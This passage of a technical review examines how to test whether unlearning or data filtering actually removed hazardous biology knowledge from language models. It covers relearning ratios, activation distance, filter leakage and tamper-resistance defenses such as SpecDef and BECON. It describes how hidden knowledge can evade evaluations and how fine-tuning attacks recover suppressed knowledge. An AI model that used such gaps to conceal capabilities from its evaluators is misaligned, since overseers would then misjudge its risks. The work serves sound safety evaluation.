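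A change tuned on 32 questions can't supply the answers to hundreds of others. If it had uncovered real knowledge, the fill-in scores should have risen too. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions, where shortcuts such as choosing the longest option already work well. The filtered models were a valuable control because a tester who attacked only the circuit-breaking models, using only multiple-choice questions, could have mistaken the same tricks for recovered virology knowledge. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to the attack, which is useful as a safeguard but provides no further evidence about what they know.

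### Distance from a retrained model

The most direct comparison of activations is to run the same inputs through the defended model and the reference and measure how far apart the results are. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, did this for models that answer questions about pictures. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions, made it forget 100 of them, and fine-tuned a reference on the other 900. Their activation distance is

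$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F}\big\|a_D(x)-a_R(x)\big\|_2,$$

where $F$ is the set of forgotten questions and $a(x)$ is a model's average activation near its last layer on question $x$.

Of the 234 unlearned models tested, 64 were set aside because they had lost too much accuracy on the retained questions. Of the remaining 170, 132 were closer to the reference in accuracy than the original model was, but 159 were farther from it in activations. The median model's activations were 13% to 31% farther from the reference than the original's, depending on the model family and question set, so by this measure leaving the original model unchanged would usually have been better.

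Geometry alone could produce much of this result. If the original model is a distance $g$ from the reference, and the treatment moves it a distance $e$ in an unrelated direction, the new distance is about $\sqrt{g^2+e^2}$, because in a space with thousands of dimensions an unrelated direction is almost always at right angles to the line between the models. An increase of 13% to 31% requires $e$ to be only 0.53 to 0.85 times $g$. Khan and colleagues recognize that larger updates produce larger distances whatever their direction. The treatments evidently didn't move the model toward the reference, but that doesn't mean they left the knowledge in place.

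Their other tests support this reading. They reordered the answer options of forgotten questions and counted how often a model that had failed the original version got every reordered version right. In the main experiment, the unlearned models did this about as often as the references, and Khan and colleagues found no sign of hidden knowledge. Yet most of those models had moved farther from the reference in activations. Hidden knowledge appeared only when they trained models on several option orders from the start, so that the models learned the content and not just the position of the right answer. On one set of science questions, the unlearned models then recovered 25% of the answers they had missed, compared with 6% for the reference. On the other set, the figures were 9% and 7%. Activation distance had grown for nearly all the models in both sets, so it didn't show which set had hidden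 knowledge.

A more basic objection is that the retrained model is "not a gold-standard oracle", as Khan and colleagues say, because it comes from one training recipe and other models trained on the same retained data could be equally valid. They trained only one reference for each model and question set. Training a second with a different random seed would have shown how far apart two models can be when neither has the knowledge. If an unlearned model is no farther from a reference than the references are from each other, it has passed the strictest test that activation distance can provide.

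The objection has more force for a reference pretrained from scratch. Each of Khan and colleagues' unlearned models started from the same pretrained weights as its reference, so a given activation probably plays a similar role in both. Two separately pretrained models may use different activations for the same feature, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's means very little. Some researchers instead use centered kernel alignment, which measures whether pairs of inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. This doesn't depend on which activation does what, but it still treats one retrained model as the right answer, and two models can score as similar without containing the same facts.

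## Defended models that relearn more slowly than the reference

A relearning ratio above 1 means that the defended model needs more training to reach the target than the reference model, which never had the knowledge. Missing knowledge alone can't explain the difference, because the reference lacks it too. The treatment must have added some obstacle to training.

In the simple model of relearning given earlier, a defended model relearns more slowly than the reference whenever the repair cost $c$ is larger than the head start $H$. So it can have a head start and still finish behind the reference. This is most likely when the material is easy to learn, because the reference then needs little training, and the head start can't exceed that amount.

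*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* gives an example from an artificial language built from several levels of rules. A network with random weights learned the bottom-level rules in a few steps. A network that had learned them and then lost them in fine-tuning took longer, because it first had to undo the suppression. But the fine-tuned network was faster than the random one on the higher-level rules, which are harder to learn, unless the fine-tuning was long. *UNO* (2025) reports a similar split for image generators. After 50 steps of relearning, the treated models produced fewer forgotten images than a retrained reference when the images were handwritten digits, but more when they were faces. Digits are presumably easier to learn. Each figure comes from only one run and 128 generated images.

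An older measure, the Anamnesis Index, is also a ratio of relearning times. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a value near 1 counts as success, while a value far above 1 may mean that the treatment changed the weights too much and made the private data easier for an attacker to find. But in work on hazardous knowledge, a high ratio is often the goal.

### Suppressing medicine during pretraining

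The highest ratios so far come from *DETER*, in which Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi of EPFL tried to make filtered models harder to teach. They pretrained models of four sizes, from 113 million to about 1 billion weights, on educational web pages. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the forget domain and biology as the neighboring field to preserve. They ranked the documents by medical content with a classifier and removed the highest-ranked until 20% of the tokens were gone. On a labeled test set, this removed 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of the documents removed weren't medical.

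They then used the most medical of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, the model took one step of gradient ascent, which raised its loss on those documents. The learning rate for that step was five times the ordinary one, or three times for the largest model. The ordinary steps in between could repair damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects. This added about 2% to the pretraining compute.

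The reference, called the filtered model here, was pretrained on the same filtered text as the suppressed model but without the gradient-ascent steps. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned both on PubMed papers until their loss on other PubMed papers matched the unfiltered model's. They searched for the learning rate at which each model relearned fastest and averaged three fine-tuning runs. The last two columns of the table give the change in loss from the unfiltered model, first for the filtered model and then for the suppressed one.

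| Weights | Filtered: tokens to target | Suppressed: tokens to target | Ratio | General text | Biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.05 | −0.03 / +0.02 | +0.49 / +1.01 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 | −0.02 / +0.03 | +0.30 / +0.73 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 | −0.02 / +0.04 | +0.40 / +0.70 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 | −0.02 / +0.01 | +0.44 / +0.59 |

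The suppression weakened the models slightly on general text and noticeably on biology. On biology questions, the largest suppressed model gave the words of the correct answer about 55% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave them, compared with 64% for the filtered model. These are geometric averages, calculated from the losses. On medical questions, the figures were below 2% for the suppressed model and 28% for the filtered model, so the suppression mainly affected medicine.

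Timing seems to matter a lot. When Glarou and Jaggi instead applied gradient ascent to the 521-million-weight filtered model after it had finished training, the ratio was only 1.06.

### What a ratio of 20 measures

In absolute terms, both models learned quickly. At 40,960 tokens per fine-tuning step, the largest filtered model reached the target in about two and a half steps and the suppressed one in about 51. Even 51 steps used only 0.01% as many tokens as the model's pretraining. *DETER* acknowledges that these amounts are small, and an attacker would have little difficulty training on that many tokens.

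The ratio is high partly because the reference needed so little training. If the reference had taken half a step more, the ratio would have been about 17; with half a step less, it would have been about 25. The suppressed model needed 1.99 million more tokens than the reference. Adding the same number to the 92 million that the strictly filtered Wikipedia model needed would give a ratio of 1.02.

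The target is also a problem, because two and a half steps amount to about 50 passages of text, too few to teach much medicine. The filtered models probably learned how PubMed papers are written. In support of this, the filtered models at the three smaller sizes got no better at medical questions on the way to the target. At 521 million weights, the filtered model's loss on the correct answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above it afterward. The suppressed model's loss went from 5.33 above the unfiltered model's to 2.32 above it, so the suppressed model was still worse at medicine than the filtered model when both had reached the same PubMed loss. Glarou and Jaggi also continued the attack on the largest models, up to 16 million tokens for the billion-weight one, and the suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones on medical questions. This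 result is better evidence of lasting resistance than the ratio of 20.

Slower relearning isn't evidence about what the suppressed model knows. In the simple model of relearning, $c-H$ is 1.99 million tokens, and $H$ can be anything from zero to 0.10 million. Overcoming the obstacle therefore takes 1.99 million tokens if the model is completely ignorant, and 2.09 million if it already has everything it needs to reach the target. A tester who sees only the total number of tokens can't tell these cases apart.

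Suppression could even put medical knowledge into the weights. Gradient ascent on a sentence lowers the probability of the words in it, so the resulting weights depend on facts that the filter had kept out. *DETER* leaves open whether suppressed models relearn slowly because they have less medical knowledge or because they organize it differently.

A high starting loss doesn't explain the slow relearning either. Optimizers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for pretraining and suppression. In one small model, sharing the averages raised the initial increase in medical loss from 0.47 to 10.99. But nearly all the extra loss disappeared within a few fine-tuning steps, and the ratio was about the same (1.62 with shared averages and 1.66 with separate ones).

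The paper's ratio for RMU was between 1.34 and 1.47 at every size, whereas RMU models in earlier experiments had ratios well below 1. Shilov and colleagues and Rathi and Radford had applied RMU to models with knowledge of the subject. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to models that had already been through the filter, which had little medical knowledge for RMU to hide. Their ratio therefore can't show how much RMU leaves behind in an unfiltered model.

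It does give a rough estimate of how much RMU alone slows relearning, which helps interpret the earlier results. If RMU's damage adds a third or more to the reference's training time, a ratio of 0.67 understates the RMU model's head start. The estimate may not apply exactly to those results, because the experiments used different strengths of RMU.

### Knowledge and resistance in the same model

Deeb and Roger warned that relearning time is a poor test of methods designed to make fine-tuning slow or difficult. Their definition of removal doesn't involve learning speed, so a model could fail to meet it and still be very hard to train.

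In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built models that are hard to train but have lost no knowledge. Their method, SpecDef, works because different weights can compute the same thing. A model that multiplies a number by 2 gives the same answer if it multiplies by 1,000 and then by 0.002. But a small change to the 0.002 has a thousand times the effect of the same change to the 2. Training therefore overshoots at an ordinary learning rate, and at a rate low enough to prevent this, the model's other weights barely move. SpecDef makes a similar change to a few of a language model's weight matrices. Even with a multiplier of a billion, the model's WMDP score hardly changed.

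They also applied SpecDef to a Llama model that had already been through an unlearning method called ELM. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised that model's WMDP-Bio score above 60% in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run at every rate they tried ruined the model's ability to predict text within about a dozen steps. The relearning ratio would be infinite, although SpecDef had removed no information. (The defense has limits: Rosati and colleagues prove that a sufficiently skilled and well-funded attacker can restore fast training.)

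Slow relearning therefore can't show that knowledge has been removed. Fast relearning is still good evidence of hidden knowledge, because an obstacle would normally slow the defended model down, so its lead over the reference needs another explanation. However, Rosati and colleagues found that small multipliers sometimes speed up training by making the gradients larger. A tester who finds a ratio below 1 should therefore check that the treatment hasn't made the model faster at learning everything.

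Other methods make training difficult only on chosen material. Many start from the condition number, $\kappa$, which is the ratio between the loss's sharpest and gentlest curvature. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, the squared distance to the best weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t$$

times the starting value. With $\kappa=10$, less than 0.003% can remain after 100 steps. With $\kappa=10{,}000$, up to 99% can remain. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that this is only an upper limit, so a large condition number doesn't guarantee slow training. Their method, BECON, also flattens the loss around the released weights, which leaves an attacker's first steps with little slope to follow.

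Adding BECON to NPO, the method that trains a model to disfavor unwanted answers, slowed relearning in tests on Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio was about 26% before relearning. Three passes of relearning raised it to 51% after NPO alone but left it at 26% with BECON added. After relearning on 60 samples, accuracy was 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON added.

The second result suggests that BECON's protection wears off with more training, and another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows this. They fine-tuned a BECON-treated Llama 2 on harmful instructions, and a moderation model flagged 1% of its responses after five passes, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. They write that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". A WMDP-Bio score that stays at 26% after three passes is therefore weak evidence that the biology knowledge is gone.

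### Relearning delay as a training objective

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn slow relearning into the goal of unlearning. They retrain a treated model on the forgotten data and add up how far its error is above the final level at each step:

$$\mathrm{RCD}=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big(\Phi_t-\Phi_{\text{final}}\big).$$

Here $\Phi_t$ is the error after $t$ steps, and $\Phi_{\text{final}}$ is the error of a model fully trained on the forgotten data. A model whose error is 3, 2 and then 1 units above $\Phi_{\text{final}}$ before reaching it scores 6. They treat a higher score as a sign that the data has less influence on the model.

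It is reasonable to read a higher score as more removal up to the score of a never-trained reference. Beyond that, a higher score can only reflect added resistance to relearning. Tran and Woo prove that, for a convex loss and gradient descent, the score is at most the condition number multiplied by the initial gap in loss. A developer can raise both without removing any knowledge, as with SpecDef and gradient ascent.

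Their own method may well remove some knowledge. At each step it mixes the weights with random numbers, much as UNDO does once, while training on the retained data and using gradient ascent on the forgotten data. Under gradient descent, the treated image classifiers had high delay scores and accuracy close to a retrained model's. But the advantage didn't carry over to image generators, which they retrained with Adam, a more common optimizer. Adding both the noise and gradient ascent to an existing method, SalUn, lowered the delay from 530 to 507, so the model relearned unwanted content slightly faster than with SalUn alone.

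### Separating resistance from missing knowledge

The Adam result is a good reason to try several optimizers. It also helps to include the one used in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their main models with the Muon optimizer and found that fine-tuning them was slower with AdamW than with Muon.

The learning rate can change the verdict completely. Rosati and colleagues tested TAR, a defense that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the TAR model scored only 31% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps. At 0.00003 it passed 60% in about 66 steps. The strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model took about 126 steps at the higher rate. A tester who tried only the lower rate on the TAR model would put its ratio above 4, while the fastest run for each model gives 0.52. (The filtered model isn't a proper reference for Llama, since the two have different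 architectures and training data, but the example shows how far the ratio can move.)

If the defended model is still slow at its best settings, the tester can measure how quickly it learns an unrelated topic that is new to both models. Researchers who design these defenses already have a similar requirement, which they call trainability. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) includes an optional condition that a defended model learn harmless data in about as many steps as the undefended one. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, states the requirement as a limit on the difference in steps. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025), a model counts as immunized only if other tasks have not become harder to learn.

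A tester can use the same measurement to correct the ratio:

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{forget}}}{\rho_{\text{unrelated}}}.$$

Suppose a defended model takes twice as long as the reference to relearn virology but eight times as long to learn an invented language. Dividing 2 by 8 gives a corrected ratio of 0.25. The model is slower than the reference at both tasks, but its delay on virology is much smaller than we would expect if it had never learned any. *DETER* does not test how quickly its models learn unrelated material, so its suppressed models might be slower at learning in general. It also pretrained only one model for each setting, so chance differences between pretraining runs could account for some of the variation.

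If a defended model learns an unrelated topic at ordinary speed, that rules out a general obstacle to learning but not one aimed at the forget domain. BECON is designed to create an obstacle of this targeted kind, and the treated Llama 2 could still learn harmless tasks. After fine-tuning, it scored 93.5% on a sentiment test, compared with 93.9% for the untreated model, and 16.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 18.2%. These final scores don't measure learning speed, but they suggest that a model treated with BECON would do well on a trainability test whether or not it still had the hazardous knowledge.

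For targeted resistance, the held-out-facts test is more informative, provided the tester keeps training until the defended model has learned the facts in T. If accuracy on the facts in V then remains at the reference's level, resistance to training is no longer a good explanation for the missing answers. If it rises well above that level, the model had the knowledge, however slowly it relearned. Training the model that far may require an unusually wide search over training settings, as it did for Deeb and Roger with RepNoise.

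If the model never learns T, as would happen with SpecDef, a low score on V is uninformative. The tester then has to rely on methods that don't change the weights, such as prompts and probes.

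## When the reference model is not fully ignorant

The tests described so far assume the reference model lacks the target knowledge, but a filtered model only approximates this. Any filter lets some of the knowledge through (leakage) and also removes harmless text that would have helped the model learn the subject later. These two errors bias the test's result in opposite directions, so a tester needs to know which one a reference has and roughly how large it is.

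### How target knowledge gets past a filter

Most simply, the reference model can learn about the topic from a document that the filter fails to flag. A filter can also classify a document correctly as a whole and still let a relevant passage through, which is how GPT-2 learned its French.

Text in other languages is a third route. The blocklist for the *Deep Ignorance* models came from English papers, so it would probably miss a laboratory protocol in Russian. This mattered little for those models because their web text was in English, but commercial developers train on many languages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists multilingual text among the reasons that filtering is hard at scale.

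Finally, a model can work things out from text that the filter was right to keep. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this in models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as a language model predicts words. One set of models trained on no viral proteins. The researchers then had each model rank mutations in viral proteins by their effects, and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. From the smallest size (8 million weights) to the largest (3 billion), the rank correlation rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones. The filtered models therefore improved about 36% as much without training on any viral proteins, presumably because viral proteins follow many of the same rules as other proteins.

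*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a general mathematical argument that the permitted data can still help with the harmful task, even when complete filtering leaves no information in the weights about the particular harmful documents removed. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge this way in practice.

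Inference is a problem for a developer who hopes that filtering makes a model safe, but it isn't a defect in a reference model. The reference should be able to make the same inferences as the defended model, because both trained on the same permitted text. The other three routes do spoil the comparison.

### What the error rates measure

A filter's recall is the share of target documents it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are about the target. Low recall leaves target documents in the training data, and low precision means the filter removes a lot of harmless text.

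The keyword blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* has a precision of 44% at a recall of 98%, figures that Shilov and colleagues mistakenly cite for the classifier. The blocklist is the whole of the strong filter and the first stage of the two-stage filters. The figures are also less informative about web text than they seem.

O'Brien and colleagues measured them on 30,330 labeled documents. Of the 10,809 threat-related ones, all but 1,027 were scientific papers from the WMDP corpus or rewritten versions of them. The other 1,027 were web pages from a sample that the blocklist had already flagged, so it was bound to catch every one. The 98% therefore shows that the blocklist catches papers like those it was built from, but not how many web pages on the same topics use none of the listed terms.

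The sampling also affects precision. On the papers and rewrites alone, precision was 58%. It fell to 44% when the test included 6,637 harmless web pages, which were in the sample only because the blocklist had flagged them. Precision is much lower on web pages alone, where Llama 3.3 70B classified only about 11% of the roughly 75,000 flagged pages as threat-related.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the leakage. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of 410 million pretraining documents, or about 35 million. If 11% of those were threat-related, it caught nearly 4 million threat-related documents. With a recall of 98% on web pages, it would have missed about 80,000 more, and with a recall of 90%, more than 400,000. The models seem to have learned little of what WMDP-Bio tests from the missed documents, since their fill-in scores stayed around chance. A larger model might have learned more from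 the same documents.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which filtering removed much less of the score. They pretrained pairs of models, one on ordinary data and one on data from which a classifier had removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of examples. At the classifier threshold they chose, the filtered model answered 30.8% of WMDP questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model, and did not do significantly worse on tests of harmless abilities.

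Random guessing scores 25%, so the share of the above-chance score that survived is

$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}=\frac{5.8}{8.7}\approx 0.67.$$

Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, which puts the share somewhere around 61% to 72%.

Two-thirds of the knowledge did not necessarily survive, because a model can beat chance on these questions without knowing the subject, as the longest-answer trick shows. If such clues were worth 4 points to both models, the part of the score that depends on knowledge would have fallen from 4.7 points to 1.8, leaving only 38% of it. A fill-in version of the test would help to show how much survived.

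The filtered model would still be a risky reference. If a developer treated the unfiltered model until it also scored 30.8%, the treatment would look complete even if both models had a good deal of the knowledge.

The experiment also shows that a classifier's test score may not predict how well it filters. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on documents written by a language model, because they had no labeled real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a prompt describing what to flag, did best, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running Claude on the whole dataset would have taken too much compute, so they tried it as a second step after the small model. This two-step filter slightly raised the score on hazardous questions, which it was meant to lower. They suspect this happened because real web documents differ too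 much from the synthetic ones.

They also read samples of the flagged documents and found that the classifier had flagged them correctly. This checks precision, but to find leakage, someone has to look at the documents the filter accepted.

### Leaving some of the Spanish in

Nobody knows how much target text a web filter misses, so Shilov and colleagues built a dataset in which they could control the amount. They had a language model translate a collection of simple English children's stories into Spanish and trained models of up to 64 million weights on both versions. Spanish was the knowledge to remove, and they pretended that the filter had missed some percentage of the Spanish stories.

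They compared filtering with their own method, Selective GradienT Masking, which reserves some weights for the target knowledge and deletes them after training. The method treats text differently depending on its label.

| Text | How the model processes it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as Spanish | Uses all the weights | Only the reserved ones |
| Confirmed as English | Reserved weights set to zero | Only the others |
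| Unlabeled | Uses all the weights | All |

The first rule puts what the model learns from labeled Spanish into the reserved weights, and the second trains the rest of the network to work without those weights.

Missed Spanish stories are in the unlabeled group, so nothing forces the model to store what it learns from them in the reserved weights. Most of it seems to end up there anyway, probably because these weights have already begun to specialize in Spanish and changing them is the easiest way to improve the predictions. Shilov and colleagues found that new Spanish text would change the reserved weights more than the others, relative to their size.

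To measure leakage, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus known amounts of Spanish and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. This gives a curve from which one can read how much Spanish text a given loss is worth. With 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, the masked model trained on 144 million missed tokens, but its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000. The leakage is

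$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.007.$$

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from any text the filter misses. Its loss on Spanish dropped quickly when the filter missed even a few stories. In a wider test that varied both kinds of labeling error, filtering matched masking at removing Spanish only when the filter caught every Spanish story. However, the masked model was worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish missed, its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

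Spanish may leak more easily than hazardous biology. Every missed story contains common Spanish words and grammar, so a model trained on a few stories learns a lot about the rest, while a missed paper on one virus mostly helps it learn about that virus.

### Wrong labels and stricter thresholds

Rathi and Radford tested labeling errors by flipping some of the labels that their token filter had assigned, from medical to non-medical and the reverse. Their classifier already disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens. If it is right with probability $a$ and each label then flips with probability $r$, the new error rate is

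$$1-a(1-r)-r(1-a).$$

With $a=0.89$ and $r=0.1$, that is about 19%. They trained models of up to 521 million weights at each error rate and found that a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective when the error rate was low, but made little difference when the filter was already poor.

A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it flags more text. Rathi and Radford found that this made models worse at medicine, but also at everything else. Larger models handled the lower threshold better, apparently because they could learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text. For a reference model, a lower threshold therefore reduces leakage but increases over-filtering.

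The results also show why F1 scores for different kinds of filter aren't comparable. The document classifier scored 0.94 on its test set and the token classifier scored 0.89, but document filtering left far more medical knowledge in the models. It lets through medical sentences in documents about other subjects, and the document classifier's score doesn't count them.

Flipping labels at random is probably a poor imitation of real errors. Random errors are spread evenly over a subject, whereas a real filter is likely to miss a whole language or a subtopic with its own vocabulary. A reference model trained on that filter's output could have little knowledge of most of virology but detailed knowledge of one family of viruses. *DETER* did not vary the quality of its classifier, so it leaves the effect of missed subtopics open.

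### How the error changes the verdict

An example shows the direction of the bias. Suppose a perfect reference would need 100 million tokens to reach the target score. A leaky reference has already learned some of the material and needs only 50 million. An over-filtered reference also lacks background biology, so it needs 160 million. The tester compares each reference with two defended models. One has hidden knowledge and relearns in 40 million tokens, while the other has lost the knowledge and needs 100 million.

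| Reference | Tokens to target | Ratio, knowledge hidden | Ratio, knowledge removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 50 million | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Perfect | 100 million | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Over-filtered | 160 million | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The leaky reference makes the defended model look better than it is. A ratio of 0.80 is close enough to 1 that a tester might attribute the difference to chance or a poor learning rate, even though the model has a large head start. The over-filtered reference makes the defended model look worse than it is, and a ratio of 0.63 would suggest that knowledge remains in a model from which it has all been removed.

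Leaks bias the other tests in the same direction. In the earlier example of the held-out-facts test, the excess recovery would have been 13 points instead of 21 if leaked facts had let the reference gain 15 points instead of 7. A leaky reference also raises the baseline for a probe, which makes less of the knowledge appear to have survived. Over-filtering has the opposite effect, because a reference without background biology is worse at inferring answers that any model with that background could work out.

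An imperfect reference can still support a clear conclusion when its error works against that conclusion. If a defended model relearns much faster than a reference known to be leaky, its lead over a perfect reference would be even larger. If it relearns no faster than an over-filtered reference, it would relearn no faster than a perfect one either, although an obstacle to training could still be hiding knowledge that remains in the model.

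### Using a weak filter and a strict one

A tester who doesn't know how far a reference is from perfect can use two. The weak filter removes only text that is clearly on the topic, so its model should relearn too quickly. The strict filter also removes neighboring subjects, so its model should relearn too slowly. If a perfect reference would fall between them, then

$$\frac{T_D}{T_{\text{strict}}}\;\le\;\rho\;\le\;\frac{T_D}{T_{\text{weak}}},$$

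where $T_D$, $T_{\text{strict}}$ and $T_{\text{weak}}$ are the tokens each model needs and $\rho$ is the ratio that a perfect reference would give. If both ends are well below 1, the defended model has a head start. If one end is below 1 and the other above it, the tester needs better references.

In the earlier comparisons of RMU with filtered models, the range was 0.08 to 0.67 for medicine but only 0.14 to 0.15 for Wikipedia biology, even though the two filters had very different effects on neighboring subjects. Shilov and colleagues converted each model's loss on medicine, chemistry and environmental science into the compute that an unfiltered model would need to match it. The weakly filtered model matched an unfiltered model trained with 7% less compute, and the strictly filtered model matched one trained with 67% less. Losing that much background knowledge hardly slowed the relearning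 of biology, so over-filtering may be a smaller problem than it sounds, at least for encyclopedia articles and small models.

The method fails if both filters miss the same documents. Two filters that use English keywords will both accept the Russian protocol, however strict one of them is. Both references would then relearn too quickly, and the whole range would be too high. Changing the threshold of a single classifier is therefore a weak form of bracketing. Bracketing works better if the strict filter finds documents in a different way, for instance by source or subject category.

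Maiwald and colleagues' protein filters are a good template for the design. Each filter removes everything the narrower ones do. They range from removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans to removing those from all viruses, and the widest also removes proteins that closely resemble viral ones but come from other organisms. Because a database records which organism each protein comes from, the filters don't depend on a classifier's prediction of what the text means.

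### Checking a reference before using it

A tester should first check the reference's score on the target, preferably in fill-in form. A tester who had seen only the multiple-choice scores of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models might have rejected them, thinking the filter had let target knowledge through. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to draw out hidden answers by putting 16 solved questions in the prompt, and separately by adding text optimized to produce correct answers. The filtered models resisted both methods well on the fill-in test.

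An average score can hide large differences between subtopics. In Maiwald and colleagues' model with 3 billion weights, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered mutation scores by an average of 0.124 over 31 tests. The drop was 0.342 for retroviruses but only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The filtered model may have inferred influenza proteins from other proteins, or the unfiltered model may never have learned much about them. Either way, the two models are too similar on influenza to show whether a treatment removed anything. A tester should therefore compare the reference with the unfiltered model on each subtopic and in each language in the training data.

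Reading a random sample of accepted documents can't rule out a large number of missed pages. In the rough estimate above, 80,000 threat-related pages were left among about 375 million accepted ones, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about two. If it contained none, the tester could be 95% confident only that such pages made up less than 0.03% of the accepted documents, which still allows for more than 110,000 of them. Searching the accepted text for specific strains, genes and techniques, in several languages, should find more. A tester can also run the filter on target documents of kinds it wasn't built from, such as forum posts or patents, and count how many it catches.

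Researchers can run the held-out-facts test on the reference model itself. A model that never learned the held-out facts shouldn't be able to produce them after retraining on the other target facts. If it can, and neither the question format nor inference from the retrained facts explains it, the held-out facts probably leaked into its original training data.

To look for over-filtering, the tester can compare the reference with the unfiltered model on neighboring subjects that the developer meant to keep. O'Brien and colleagues scored high-school and college biology separately for this purpose. The tester can also teach both models a harmless biology topic that neither has learned. If the reference learns it much more slowly, it will probably learn the target subject too slowly as well.

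### Do larger models learn more from what slips through?

In the experiments so far, filtering has been more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion weights, and Maiwald and colleagues found it for strict filters in models of up to 3 billion weights. They also cite a study by Roland and colleagues that reports the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion weights.

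Others expect larger models to need better filters, because they learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behavior. The number of planted documents needed stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. If missed documents work the same way, a filter that misses a fixed percentage will let through more than are needed to teach the model the filtered knowledge once the dataset is large enough. The comparison is loose, because planted documents all teach the same simple behavior, while missed documents cover thousands of facts. *DETER* suggests that removing target passages from otherwise acceptable documents may become more important with scale. Rathi and Radford, despite their own results, think the trend could reverse in very capable models.

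The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measure the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. In the protein experiment, both kinds of model improved, but the unfiltered ones improved faster, so the gap widened. A larger filtered model can therefore know more about the target than a smaller one and still be further behind the unfiltered model of its own size. A wide gap makes hidden knowledge easier to detect, which is useful in a reference, but leaked facts would still bias the result.

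The protein results also provide little evidence about missed documents, because the filter used database labels and so missed few viral proteins. Rathi and Radford's evidence is more relevant. Their larger models trained on more text, including more medical passages that the filter had missed, but filtering was still more effective for them than for smaller models.

There is little public evidence about filtering for much larger models. Casper and colleagues report that one test on gpt-oss, a family of open models from OpenAI with up to about 120 billion weights, found filtering ineffective. They add that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed, which makes it hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model's size or from a poor filter. They consider it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Until someone measures this, a larger reference model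 needs its own checks, because a filter that produced a good reference at 7 billion weights may not produce one at 100 billion.

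## What a reference model costs and which cheaper substitutes hold up

A reference takes about as much computation as the model under test, because it has to go through the whole of pretraining again. The usual estimate is

$$C\approx 6PD,$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $P$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each token, a weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training calculates the adjustments. The *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, so the rule gives about $2.3\times10^{22}$ operations for each.

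O'Brien and colleagues measured $3.14\times10^{22}$ floating-point operations, about 40% more than estimated. They attribute most of the excess to a technique that saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Training one model took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, or 15,632 chip-hours. A $476,000 compute contract covered all the project's pretraining. The released models account for four pretraining runs and eight annealing runs, so a single model cost roughly $110,000, or less if the contract also paid for trial runs.

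The most demanding version of the filter used $2.62\times10^{20}$ operations, equal to 0.83% of the training run's computation. About 70% of this went into labeling documents, rewriting papers in other styles and training the classifier. This preparation doesn't have to grow with the dataset, so the filter's computation should be a smaller share of the training run for larger models.

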